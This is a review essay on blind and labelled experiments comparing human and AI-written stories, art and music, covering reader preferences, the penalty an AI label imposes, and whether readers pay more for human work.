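In the other test, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked people to tell human pictures from AI ones. Hanania reports in *Can AI Replace Me Already?* that they got 60.6% right and generally preferred the AI pictures, including many who said they disliked AI art. Alexander had warned them that both the human and the AI pictures came in a variety of styles, but *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, a post on his blog, explains that they judged by style anyway, for instance by assuming that anything resembling an oil painting was human.

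Alexander also deliberately excluded some of the clues people would have in ordinary life, and concluded only that most people struggle to identify AI art from subtle differences in style and quality. The preference result is similarly limited, because someone who likes a hand-picked AI picture may still dislike most of the AI pictures in their feed.

### Complete stories and everyday texts

In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, published in August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) reports the results of a test on eight pieces of flash fiction (complete stories of a few hundred words). ChatGPT wrote four of them, and Lawrence and three other fantasy novelists, including Robin Hobb, wrote the rest. The four novelists have sold around 15 million books between them, but the AI stories scored higher on average and one of them came top, which Lawrence reports with some dismay.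 The public correctly identified whether a human or AI wrote three of the stories, got three wrong and couldn't decide on the other two. One of the novelists also took the test, getting four out of five guesses wrong and naming two AI stories as the best. In a similar test two years earlier, the humans had done better overall.

Lawrence's voters were mostly people who follow a fantasy novelist's blog, so any bias would probably favour the novelists. But the novelists usually write long series, not flash fiction. The number of votes also fell from about 3,000 on who wrote the first story to 1,129 on the rating of the last, so the same people didn't judge every story. With only four stories on each side, one weak entry could change the result, and Lawrence says the test wasn't rigorous.

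In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) ran a smaller experiment with longer stories. He gave 20 volunteers at a public library in Mortara, in northern Italy, three complete stories of 1,331 to 1,807 words. Alberto Moravia published one in 1954, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two to imitate its plot and style. The readers didn't know that any AI was involved. They scored each story out of 10, and Farrell excluded two people who hadn't scored all three.

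| Story | Average score | First places (ties allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Moravia | 6.83 | 6 |
| AI story 1 | 7.33 | 9 |
| AI story 2 | 7.42 | 7 |

The AI stories scored higher on average, but the gap is small enough that it could be chance. With 18 readers, each average has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about half a point, roughly the size of the gap. The AI stories took 16 of the 22 first places, or 73%, but they would have taken 67% if readers had picked at random, because two of the three stories were by AI. Moravia's readers showed no sign of finding the imitations lacking, but an experiment with one Moravia story and 18 readers can't establish that people like AI stories better.

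In their comments, some readers attributed the AI stories to Cesare Pavese or Italo Calvino, both contemporaries of Moravia. Moravia's own story reminded one reader of an English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby. Farrell suggests that the imitations seemed more stereotypically Italian than the original.

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, covers the widest range of languages. It used 16 collections of text in nine languages, mostly everyday material such as news, answers to questions, student essays and encyclopedia articles. The 19 judges were native speakers who worked on or studied language technology, and they identified the human text 87.6% of the time on average. Their accuracy ranged from no better than chance for Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles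 to perfect for Russian news.

Wang and colleagues found that these experts usually knew which text was human, yet their preferences were evenly split between human and machine. When they couldn't clearly tell, they strongly tended to favour the machine's text. So being able to spot AI writing didn't mean disliking it, at least among people who work with it. The result is hard to compare with the others because the judges were so unusual and, for most of the texts, weren't really blind to the source.

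### Imitations of famous authors

The most informative study had trained and untrained readers judge the same pairs of excerpts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Each piece was an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the excerpt's content. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline.

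The AI excerpts were of two kinds:

- **Prompted.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions as the human writers.
- **Fine-tuned.** Chakrabarty and colleagues took 30 of the authors, all living, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o further on each one's complete works. They held back the original passages that the human writers had been asked to recreate.

The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. They saw one human and one AI excerpt in random order and had to pick the better written one. In a separate task, they read a passage by the real author and picked the excerpt closer to it in style. The table below gives the approximate share of picks that went to the AI.

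| Judges | Prompted, quality | Prompted, style | Fine-tuned, quality | Fine-tuned, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Its figure for general readers judging the quality of fine-tuned excerpts is 5.42, which sounds as if they picked the AI more than five times as often. But if p is the AI's share of the picks, the odds ratio compares the AI's odds of winning, p/(1 − p), with the human's, (1 − p)/p. It is therefore the square of the ordinary odds:

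odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)]²

If p = 0.7, readers picked the AI a little more than twice as often as the human, and the formula gives (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4. The paper reports the fine-tuned shares directly, and the prompted shares in the table come from reversing this formula.

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports figures that look more lopsided. The experts preferred the human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7% of cases, but preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. These figures probably count each pair once, by the majority of its three expert judges. If each judge independently has a 73.5% chance of picking the human excerpt, at least two of the three will pick it about 83% of the time.

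General readers agreed with one another very little. On a scale called kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on the quality of prompted pairs and 0.12 on fine-tuned ones. The MFA-trained readers scored 0.41 and 0.67. The 70% is therefore an average over people who mostly liked different excerpts, so it's a poor guide to which of two excerpts any one of them would enjoy. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the disagreement to diverse tastes. Some of it may be careless clicking, although the judges had to write two or three sentences justifying each choice.

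### The New York Times quiz

The best-known blind comparison is a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in The New York Times in March 2026. According to FlowingData (2026), the quiz shows readers five pairs of short passages and asks which passage in each pair reads better. One passage comes from a published human work and the other from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite that figure as independent support for their findings.

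The quiz also showed how people split on each pair. Ludditus (2026), in *I might not be human, after all*, recorded the figures on 10 March. An essay on the quiz, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, gives different, probably later, figures. The table shows the share who picked the AI passage in each set.

| Genre | Human passage | 10 March | Probably later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 66% | 50% |
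| Fantasy | Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 54% | 49% |
| Science writing | Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 69% | 65% |
| Historical fiction | Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 51% | 44% |
| Poetry | Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% | 48% |
| Average | | 57.6% | 51.2% |

Neither average matches the headline's 54%. The AI's share probably fell as more people voted, and the Times calculated its figure at some point between the two, but nobody has confirmed this. The 54% might instead be the share of readers who picked the AI in most of the five pairs. It is less plausible that the gap comes from readers quitting partway through. Assuming the number of votes never rose from one pair to the next, at least three quarters of readers would have had to quit right after the science pair for the later figures to average 54%.

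The AI's share on the McCarthy pair fell from 66% to 50%, and that fall matters more than the exact headline figure. If the totals are cumulative, later voters must have picked McCarthy more often than Claude. They may have known the book, or they may have read about the quiz and tried to catch the machine. Either way, the result moved by 16 points because the mix of voters changed.

Sampling error from the number of readers is tiny by comparison. For a single pair it is about

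√(0.5 × 0.5 / 86,000) ≈ 0.0017, or 0.2 percentage points

This is the right margin for a question about those two passages. For a question about AI and human writing in general, the sample is five pairs of passages, and they disagree with each other a good deal. The later shares have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the standard error of their average is

8.0 / √5 ≈ 3.6 percentage points

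With only five pairs, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 61%. Another 50 pairs would narrow it, but another 86,000 readers would make little difference. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the five pairs as a random sample of writing, which they weren't.

The AI comes out ahead only because of the science pair. Without it, the AI's average is 47.8% and the human writing wins narrowly. The *Hot take* essay strongly prefers the human writing in nearly every pair, but rates the Sagan excerpt the least impressive of the five. A better Sagan excerpt might have changed the overall result to a preference for human writing.

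The Times also obtained its passages in an odd way. mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, points out that the newspaper had Claude select the piece of strong human writing and then write its own version. It's unclear which side this helped, since Claude might have picked passages that were famous or ones that were easy to rework. mleddy adds that many readers of American poetry would recognise one of the passages at once, so that comparison wasn't blind for them.

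The quiz also did not let readers reject both passages in a pair. A reader called Ludditus picked the AI passage in all five pairs, but found both the human and AI writing artificial and pretentious, and found it painful to choose between them. The quiz counted these choices as five votes for AI writing.

### Why the results differ

The MFA-trained and general readers in the imitation study judged the same pairs, so the difference between the two groups can't come from the texts. They were 30 points apart on quality with prompted AI, and their written reasons help explain the gap. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, and often said that a piece was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

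*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five earlier datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. It measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and how much the mood varies, and used them to train a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters. The mainly non-expert cluster cared most about readability and rich language, while the mainly expert cluster cared more about how themes develop and how the emotional tone changes.

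As in conjoint analysis, the idea is that a reader's liking for a story is a weighted sum of its features. With only two features it would be

liking = w₁ × (readability) + w₂ × (thematic development)

Suppose an AI story scores 8 for readability and 4 for thematic development, while a human story scores 5 and 8. A lay reader who weights readability at 0.8 and thematic development at 0.2 prefers the AI story, by 7.2 to 5.6. An expert who weights them at 0.3 and 0.7 prefers the human story, by 7.1 to 5.2. A panel of ten of these lay readers and three of these experts would vote for the AI story by ten to three, while a panel of three lay readers and ten experts would vote for the human story by the same margin.

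Marco and colleagues think such differences largely explain why earlier studies conflict. In the studies they list, average readers preferred AI poems even to those of canonical poets such as Shakespeare, while literary critics ranked the Spanish-language writer Patricio Pron's film synopses above GPT-4's. The quality of the human writers doesn't explain this pattern, since the canonical poets were the ones who lost to AI. But the critics and lay readers in the five datasets mostly judged different texts, which may account for some of the difference between the clusters. The imitation study is better evidence on this point.

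Readers can disagree about the same sentence. In the quiz's McCarthy passage, a character dismisses the question of what men think of war by saying, "As well ask men what they think of stone." The *Hot take* essay praises the comparison because stone, like war, endures and existed before people did. In *AI and beauty*, Wageman, an English teacher, says the sentence turns around oddly and that no one speaks like this. Wageman preferred Claude's plainer passage but clicked on McCarthy's, having guessed that a person wrote it.

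People preferred accessible writing long before AI. A commenter on Read's newsletter recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the poets' names. The students consistently preferred the mediocre poems and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent. But if the question is what most people would choose to read, experts' judgments shouldn't override those of lay readers.

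Whether a model is prompted or fine-tuned also makes a large difference. For the same authors, with both kinds of readers pooled, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of the quality picks by a median of 13.4 percentage points over prompting, and its share of the style picks by 34.2 points. The effect on quality picks ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 46, depending on the author, and had little to do with how much of the author's work was available for training.

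Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that annoy trained readers. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA-trained readers, but not general readers, were much less likely to pick a prompted excerpt if it had a high detection score, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. A test that uses a model's default style therefore underestimates how well AI writing can do with trained readers, though few people currently read the output of a model fine-tuned on one novelist.

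The evidence on genre is weak. Poetry may suit AI because, as Mauk observes in a post about the quiz, poems can be short, needn't tell a coherent story and are often better for being difficult, which casual readers don't enjoy. But the AI did worse with Bishop's poem in the quiz than with Sagan's science writing. With only one pair per genre, the results may reflect the choice of passages rather than the genre.

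The human writing in the comparison varies at least as much as the AI writing. Moravia was represented by a single story, and Lawrence's novelists were working in an unfamiliar form. Wageman objects that the MFA writers had to imitate somebody else, which probably made their prose worse than writing in their own voices would have. This objection seems right, so the study is good evidence that AI can outdo capable young writers at imitating Han Kang, but weaker evidence that readers would prefer AI to what those writers publish under their own names.

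### What an excerpt leaves out

Mauk's main objection is that people buy whole books, not single paragraphs. Readers of a detective novel enjoy seeing the clues fit together and the characters behave as they would, and a quiz can't include any of that. Mauk also suspects that readers value clarity and simple rhetorical devices more in an isolated paragraph than in the middle of a book. FlowingData makes a similar point and expects that longer passages would favour human writers, for now.

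Excerpts can also be unfair to the human writer because they leave out context. McCarthy wrote the lines about war for readers who had already spent hundreds of pages with the character who speaks them, while Claude wrote its passage to stand alone. The imitation study avoids this problem because the MFA writers and the models all wrote self-contained excerpts to the same outline.

Lawrence deliberately chose very short stories. Readers wouldn't have sat through eight novellas, and Lawrence thinks the humans would have won so easily at that length that nobody would have learned anything. Testing at the length where the AI begins to struggle is a more useful way to track progress. Lawrence's test is one of the AI's clearest wins, but because the stories were so short, Lawrence doesn't take the result to extend to books.

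Chakrabarty and colleagues go further in defending excerpts, arguing that 450 words are enough to isolate the voice and quality a writer has to sustain throughout a longer work, and that people write novels piece by piece. They concede that the models they tested couldn't manage plot and consistency over thousands of words unaided, but say it is only a matter of time before models can. In an interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, a team member was fairly confident that their result on imitating style would hold for longer writing, because voice shows up quickly.

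That argument is good for voice but poor for plot, because readers can hear a narrator's voice in a paragraph but can't tell from it whether the ending will be satisfying or whether the voice will become tiresome by the tenth chapter. Farrell's library stories had complete plots and the human author still didn't win, which is weak evidence against the idea that AI fiction fails once it has to tell a story. However, the stories were under 2,000 words, and ChatGPT had Moravia's plot to work from.

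The preferences people show between short excerpts are still real. Much of what people read is as short as these excerpts, including product descriptions, social media posts and the summaries at the top of search results. A blind comparison of such texts tests nearly the whole experience of reading them. Short samples also affect which longer works people read, since many buyers decide on a book from its first page. An AI novel with an excellent opening and a senseless plot could therefore sell well to people who would regret buying it.

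To apply these results to longer works, a researcher would have to show that people who prefer an author's paragraphs also prefer the author's books, and none of these tests measured that. Mauk chose the human passage in four of the quiz's five pairs, but didn't think this was meaningful evidence of a preference for human novels.

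## Does hiding the author remove a bias or something people care about?

Many orchestras audition musicians behind a screen so that the judges can't see the player's sex or race. A restaurant that doesn't mention the pork in its soup also withholds information, but some of its customers would have good reason to complain. Hiding the author of a story could be like either case. If people mark AI work down out of prejudice, a blind test gives a truer picture of what they like. But if they care who made the work, a blind test withholds information they would have used to choose.

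### What changes when only the label changes

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, is the largest project on the label effect, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. Readers rated a poem or story after hearing either that a person had written it or that an AI had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an account from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school at the University of Michigan. On a seven-point scale, that turns a 5 into about a 4.7.

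Raj, Berg and Seamans tried to shrink this penalty by changing the story's point of view, describing the AI in human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing worked reliably. In one experiment, readers rated prize-winning stories by human writers about 0.39 points lower when told that an AI had written them. The drop was just as large when they were told that a person had written them with an AI's help. As Raj points out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, none of this is evidence about how good AI writing is, because the text stayed the same.

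Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg varied the text as well as the label. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with a label that was sometimes false. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. But the AI stories themselves scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). If an AI label lowers ratings by about 6% and the AI text raises them by about 6%, readers who know the truth should rate the two kinds of story about equally. This is a rough guess, since the two figures come from different stories and different readers.

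In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found much the same balance in a single experiment. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells an incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people judged five pairs each, picking the passage that better fitted a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

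| Labels | People who picked the AI passage | AI models that picked the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

A common measure of the gap between two proportions is Cohen's h. For the human judges it is

h = 2 arcsin √0.615 − 2 arcsin √0.478 ≈ 0.28

By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The AI models' figure is 0.70.

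The human result has a simple interpretation. Suppose that a share s of choices just follow the "human" label, and that the rest ignore it and go to the AI passage with probability t. Then

true labels: (1 − s)t = 0.478

swapped labels: (1 − s)t + s = 0.615

Subtracting gives s = 0.137, so t = 0.478/0.863 ≈ 0.554. About one choice in seven would follow the label, and the AI would win 55.4% of the rest, almost exactly its share in the blind group. The same figures would arise if the labels influenced everyone slightly.

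Queneau's fame may explain part of the swing, because the labels named him and GPT-4. Haverals and Martin retested with generic labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the bias remained, but they ran this test only with AI models as judges.

For images, the broadest evidence is de Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*. It found a small bias against AI in viewers' perceptions, a small bias in their emotions and valuations (94 effect sizes from 27 studies), and a moderate bias in their judgements about knowledge and meaning. The bias varied with viewers' age and the style of the art, so it may not be permanent. In PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*, de Rooij compares it to nineteenth-century anxiety about photography.

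The results for music are less clear. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI-generated tracks to 178 people. Those who believed the tracks were film soundtracks liked them more (3.18 out of 5) than those who knew AI had made them (2.88). But after adjustment for differences between listeners, the gap fell to 0.21 points, which could be chance. The difference in ratings between the two AI programs used to make the tracks was nearly three times as large.

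Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, had 152 people compare an AI track with a human one. For calm music, 41% preferred the AI track when the labels were true and 72% when they were swapped. For upbeat music, the figures were 37% and 50%. The labels did not significantly affect which track people thought was better at producing the intended mood.

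Some experiments find no reliable penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name and 4.52 with Claude's. Based on the spread of the ratings, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −0.24 to 0.64, which is compatible with no penalty or with one as large as Raj, Berg and Seamans found. Todasco and Cesare excluded another 43 people, one in seven of those recruited, who couldn't say afterwards who the author was supposed to be. If many readers forget a label within five minutes, it probably doesn't matter much to them, at least for a 200-word story.

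### Cola, forgeries, handmade bowls and hidden ingredients

A cola's brand can bias people's judgement, but it can also be something they care about. In *Neural Correlates of Behavioral Preference for Culturally Familiar Drinks* (2004), Samuel McClure and colleagues gave people two cups of Coke and told them the brand of only one. People tended to prefer the cup they knew was Coke, and few of them would defend that as a judgement about taste. In 1985, Coca-Cola changed its recipe after taste tests with almost 200,000 people had favoured the new one. So many customers protested that the company brought the old drink back within three months. The tests were probably right about which drink people liked better by the sip. But they didn't measure whether customers wanted the drink they had grown up with. Many did, and it's hard to call that wish an error.

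The case for caring about provenance is stronger with forgeries. A Rotterdam museum bought a painting in the 1930s as a Vermeer, and experts praised it as one of his best. In 1945 the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren confessed to painting it. Visitors who then lost interest weren't prejudiced, because they had come to see what a seventeenth-century painter had achieved, and the picture was no longer evidence of that. An expert who had praised the brushwork and now found it clumsy would be harder to defend, since the brushwork hadn't changed.

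Someone who pays extra for a hand-thrown bowl may know that they couldn't tell it from a factory copy by touch. They want a potter to have made it, and a blind test can't show that they are wrong to want this. If they also believe that handmade bowls last longer, that part of their preference rests on a factual claim that could be false.

A commenter on Read's newsletter compares AI writing to concealed poison. Lead and antifreeze taste sweet, so people might prefer them to a plain cracker in a blind test, but only because someone had withheld information they needed. The commenter is right about blind tests but assumes that AI writing is harmful, which is much of what people disagree about. Pork is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on harm. Someone who keeps kosher may enjoy a soup without knowing it contains pork, and would still be right to say afterwards that they never wanted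 it.

I. A. Richards gave unsigned poems to Cambridge students, and his own account of the results in *Practical Criticism* (1929) is more complicated than the one from another of Read's commenters. The students had a week to write about each set of poems, and usually read each poem several times. They were often hard on John Donne, Gerard Manley Hopkins and D. H. Lawrence, and kinder to some minor poets, but they also disliked a poem by Longfellow, so they didn't simply favour easy verse. Richards mainly blamed poor reading habits, such as missing a poem's plain meaning or falling back on stock responses.

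A famous name can make a student pretend to admire a poem they don't understand, which is a good reason to remove it. But the name can also be useful information. A confusing line by Donne is worth rereading because it probably makes sense, while a reader has less reason to reread a confusing line they know came from a weak chatbot. So even someone who cares only about the words may want to know who wrote them, to decide how carefully to read.

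### Telling a prejudice from a considered preference

If an author label changes judgements that have nothing to do with the author, that suggests bias. Haverals and Martin asked which passage fitted a style better, and who wrote a passage has no bearing on whether it sounds Cockney. The 13.7-point swing they found therefore looks more like bias than a considered wish for human work, although some people may have used the question to express a general preference.

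One of the styles was the lipogram, here a text without the letter "e". The English translation of Queneau's version followed this rule, while GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The AI judges picked GPT-4's text 29% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 64% of the time when it was credited to a human. Some praised it for avoiding the letter. The human judges picked it less often under the false label (6 of 33) than under the true one (12 of 31). These samples are small, but they suggest that people rely less on the label when they can check the text against a clear rule.

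The same check applies to the meta-analysis of visual art. A painting's colours are the same whoever painted it, so if the label changes how people see them, that is a bias. A picture's meaning depends partly on what somebody was trying to express, so viewers can reasonably consider the artist when judging it. The label had its largest effect on judgements about meaning, as one would expect if it is partly legitimate to care who made a picture.

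It also matters whether people's beliefs about how a work was made are true. Readers in Todasco and Cesare's experiment guessed that a story took 148 minutes to write when it carried a human name, 75 minutes with no name and 6 minutes when it carried Claude's. Six minutes is, if anything, an overestimate, since Claude produces 200 words in seconds. So a reader who values the labour in a story learns something true from an accurate AI label. Readers who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.37 among those who saw Claude's name, but they may have inferred the effort from their enjoyment.

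The prize-winning stories lost the same amount whether readers were told that AI had helped write them or had written them. If readers cared only about effort, they should have minded AI help less. Any mention of AI may trigger a crude reaction, or some readers may want work with no AI in it at all, just as someone who keeps kosher won't eat soup with even a little pork. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* found that perceived authenticity accounts for much of the penalty, but either reaction could shape what readers consider authentic. Researchers could learn more by describing the collaboration accurately, for instance by telling readers that a novelist spent three weeks revising an AI draft, and seeing whether the penalty shrinks.

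Many listeners in Stammer and colleagues' study objected to AI music for reasons other than its sound, saying that AI companies had used musicians' work without consent or that the music would put musicians out of work. Others said they didn't mind where a song came from if it was good. Lack of consent is a serious reason not to buy a song, but it isn't a reason to hear the melody as worse, so someone can consistently find a tune lovely and not want it. A single rating of how much they like the song mixes these two judgments, so researchers should ask about them separately.

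The most direct test would be to show people their own blind and labelled judgements and ask which they stand by. An audition judge who learned that they had been marking women down would probably be embarrassed and change the marks, but the kosher diner would still refuse pork. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri came close to this test by telling listeners about the swapped labels at the end and asking them to reflect, and Salvi and colleagues let people reconsider their books after learning which ones were sponsored. A full version would have people choose again between the same AI and human pieces, knowing who made each one and which they had picked blind. Whether they would also give something up for the human piece is a separate, harder test.

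### Are blind choices hidden guesses?

People can still try to guess the author when researchers hide the name. Read argues that this happens in quizzes such as the one in The New York Times, where readers want the human passage, misjudge from the style which one it is, and so pick the AI passage. On this account, a blind choice measures how well people recognise AI writing and is weak evidence of which passage they like.

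The argument becomes easier to test with a formula. Let q be the share of readers who believe that the AI piece is the human one. Suppose that readers with this belief pick the AI piece with probability a, and readers with the opposite belief pick it with probability b. Then

AI's share of the picks = qa + (1 − q)b

If readers care only about authorship, a is 1 and b is 0, and the AI's share equals the share of readers it fooled. If authorship plays no part, a and b are equal and q makes no difference. The hidden-guess account therefore predicts that people's choices will follow their beliefs about the author, and that the AI's share will fall as readers learn to recognise AI text, which lowers q.

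People's choices are quite strongly associated with their beliefs about who made the work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed Scott Alexander's AI art test, in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI and then named a favourite. People thought their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while others thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed a person had made it.

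Read would expect this, but people may also love a picture first and then conclude that only a human could have made it. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference, and their data can't separate it from the hidden guess. The link was weaker among people who liked AI art most (16.6 percentage points) than among those who liked it least (24.8), which fits the hidden guess. But it was still substantial among those who liked AI art most, who had little obvious reason to favour human work.

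Even if beliefs do drive choices, wrong guesses explain little of the AI's success with poems. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed Porter and Machery's experiment, in which unlabelled AI poems scored 1.12 points higher than human ones on a seven-point scale. Readers believed the AI poems were human 61% of the time and the human poems 55% of the time, a difference of only 6 points. They rated a poem 0.89 points higher when they believed it was human. If that whole gap came from the belief, wrong guesses would account for

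0.06 × 0.89 ≈ 0.05 points

of the AI's lead, or about 5% of it. The readers mostly just liked the AI poems better.

In the art test, AI pictures made up 55.6% of people's favourites, slightly more than their share of the test, even though people thought 42% of the AI pictures were human-made, compared with 63% of the human pictures. If people had been choosing pictures they believed were human-made, human pictures should have dominated the favourites.

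The blind group in Haverals and Martin's experiment is also a problem for the argument, because nothing in the task mentioned AI, though some participants may have suspected it anyway. If believing something about the author has the same effect as reading it on a label, then a = 0.615 and b = 0.478, and readers who guessed at random would pick the AI passage 54.7% of the time. The observed figure was 55.3%, only 0.6 points higher, which leaves almost nothing for wrong guesses to explain.

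The calm music fits the argument much better. Among Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's unlabelled listeners, 76.5% thought the AI track was human, including 32 of the 34 who preferred it. With a = 0.72 and b = 0.41 from the labelled groups, the formula predicts that 65% of unlabelled listeners would choose the AI track, and 69% did. If listeners had guessed at random which track was human, the formula would have predicted about 57%, so wrong guesses may well have produced a good part of the AI track's lead. But this result comes from one pair of tracks, with about 50 listeners in each group.

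Read expects that people may come to prefer clumsier prose because it seems human, and says that social media users already treat em dashes and certain contrasts as suspicious. This prediction is harder to check because it requires testing the same readers before and after they learn the signs of AI writing. The AI's share fell as more people took the Times quiz, which would fit the prediction, but a change in who was taking it could also explain the fall. The MFA-trained readers who avoided AI excerpts with obvious signs of their origin may have recognised that a machine wrote them, or may just have disliked the clichés.

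The clearest evidence against a general version of the argument comes from the language-technology experts in Wang and colleagues' study. They usually knew which text was human, so they should usually have picked it if they wanted human writing for its own sake, but they picked it only about half the time. These experts may care less than most people about who wrote a news article or an encyclopedia entry, and the result might be different for novels.

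Suspicion may also make it harder to run a blind test. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)*, a study of suspicion in marketplace book reviews, cites research in which people trusted AI writing less only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human work. Similarly, listeners in Stammer and colleagues' study who expected a mixture rated the AI tracks 2.87 out of 5, almost the same as the 2.88 from listeners who knew that all the tracks were AI. A researcher could test the learning prediction by teaching a random half of readers to recognise AI prose and then giving everyone the same unlabelled pairs. If the trained readers shifted towards the human pieces, the researcher would still need to find out whether they wanted a human author or had learned to dislike common features of AI prose, such as em dashes.

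## Do people who say they prefer human work act on it?

People who say they prefer human work mostly don't pay more for it when they have to spend real money. But only a handful of experiments have tested this, and the sums were small. Streaming and sales figures cover far more people, but bots, rankings and missing labels distort them so much that they are poor evidence for or against demand for AI content.

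### Paying for the end of a story

For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) ran what they believe was the first experiment to measure how much money or time people would actually spend on creative work by AI. In December 2024, they recruited 654 people in the United States, who all read a short biography of the acclaimed author Jason Brown and then the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in his style. In the story, a professor struggling to finish a novel hears from a student who has used AI for a fiction assignment. Abel and Johnson told half the participants that ChatGPT had written the story, and told the rest only that it was representative of Brown's writing, which implied that he had written it.

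The story stopped as the professor began to reply to the student. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing a text to read the ending.

These bids were binding. Abel and Johnson used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, named after its inventors, which makes an honest bid the best one. With money, it works like this:

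- The participant names the most they would pay.
- The computer draws a price at random.
- If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant reads the ending and pays the price drawn, which may be well below the bid.
- If the price is higher than the bid, the participant keeps the money and never finds out how the story ends.

Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader. Bidding 30 cents instead of 20 changes the result only if the price is between 20 and 30, in which case the reader pays more than the ending is worth to them. Bidding 10 matters only if the price is between 10 and 20, and then the reader misses the chance to buy the ending for less than it is worth to them. The reader therefore gains nothing by bidding anything other than 20 cents. Researchers usually have to explain this, since many people's first instinct is to haggle. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on subscriptions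 to AI assistants, participants read that their bid could not affect the price, and then had to pass two comprehension checks.

The penalty for a careless bid is small, however. If every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, a bid that is wrong by d cents has a d/50 chance of making a difference, and then costs d/2 cents on average:

average loss = d/50 × d/2 = d²/100 cents

Someone who is off by 10 cents loses one cent, so the method gives people a reason to be honest but little reason to think hard.

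After bidding, participants rated the story. The main results were as follows:

| | Presented as Brown's | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money offered for the ending | 18.0 cents | 17.8 cents |
| Work offered for the ending | 2.34 minutes | 2.30 minutes |
| Time spent on the first part | 162 seconds | 158 seconds |
| "The narrator sounds authentic" (0–10) | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| "Deserves to be published in a top literary journal" (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.8 |

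The AI label lowered an overall quality index by 0.28 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average). The bids differed by 0.2 cents, which could easily be chance, as could the differences in work and reading time. The computer drew a required typing time of one minute, and 542 of the 654 participants had offered at least that much.

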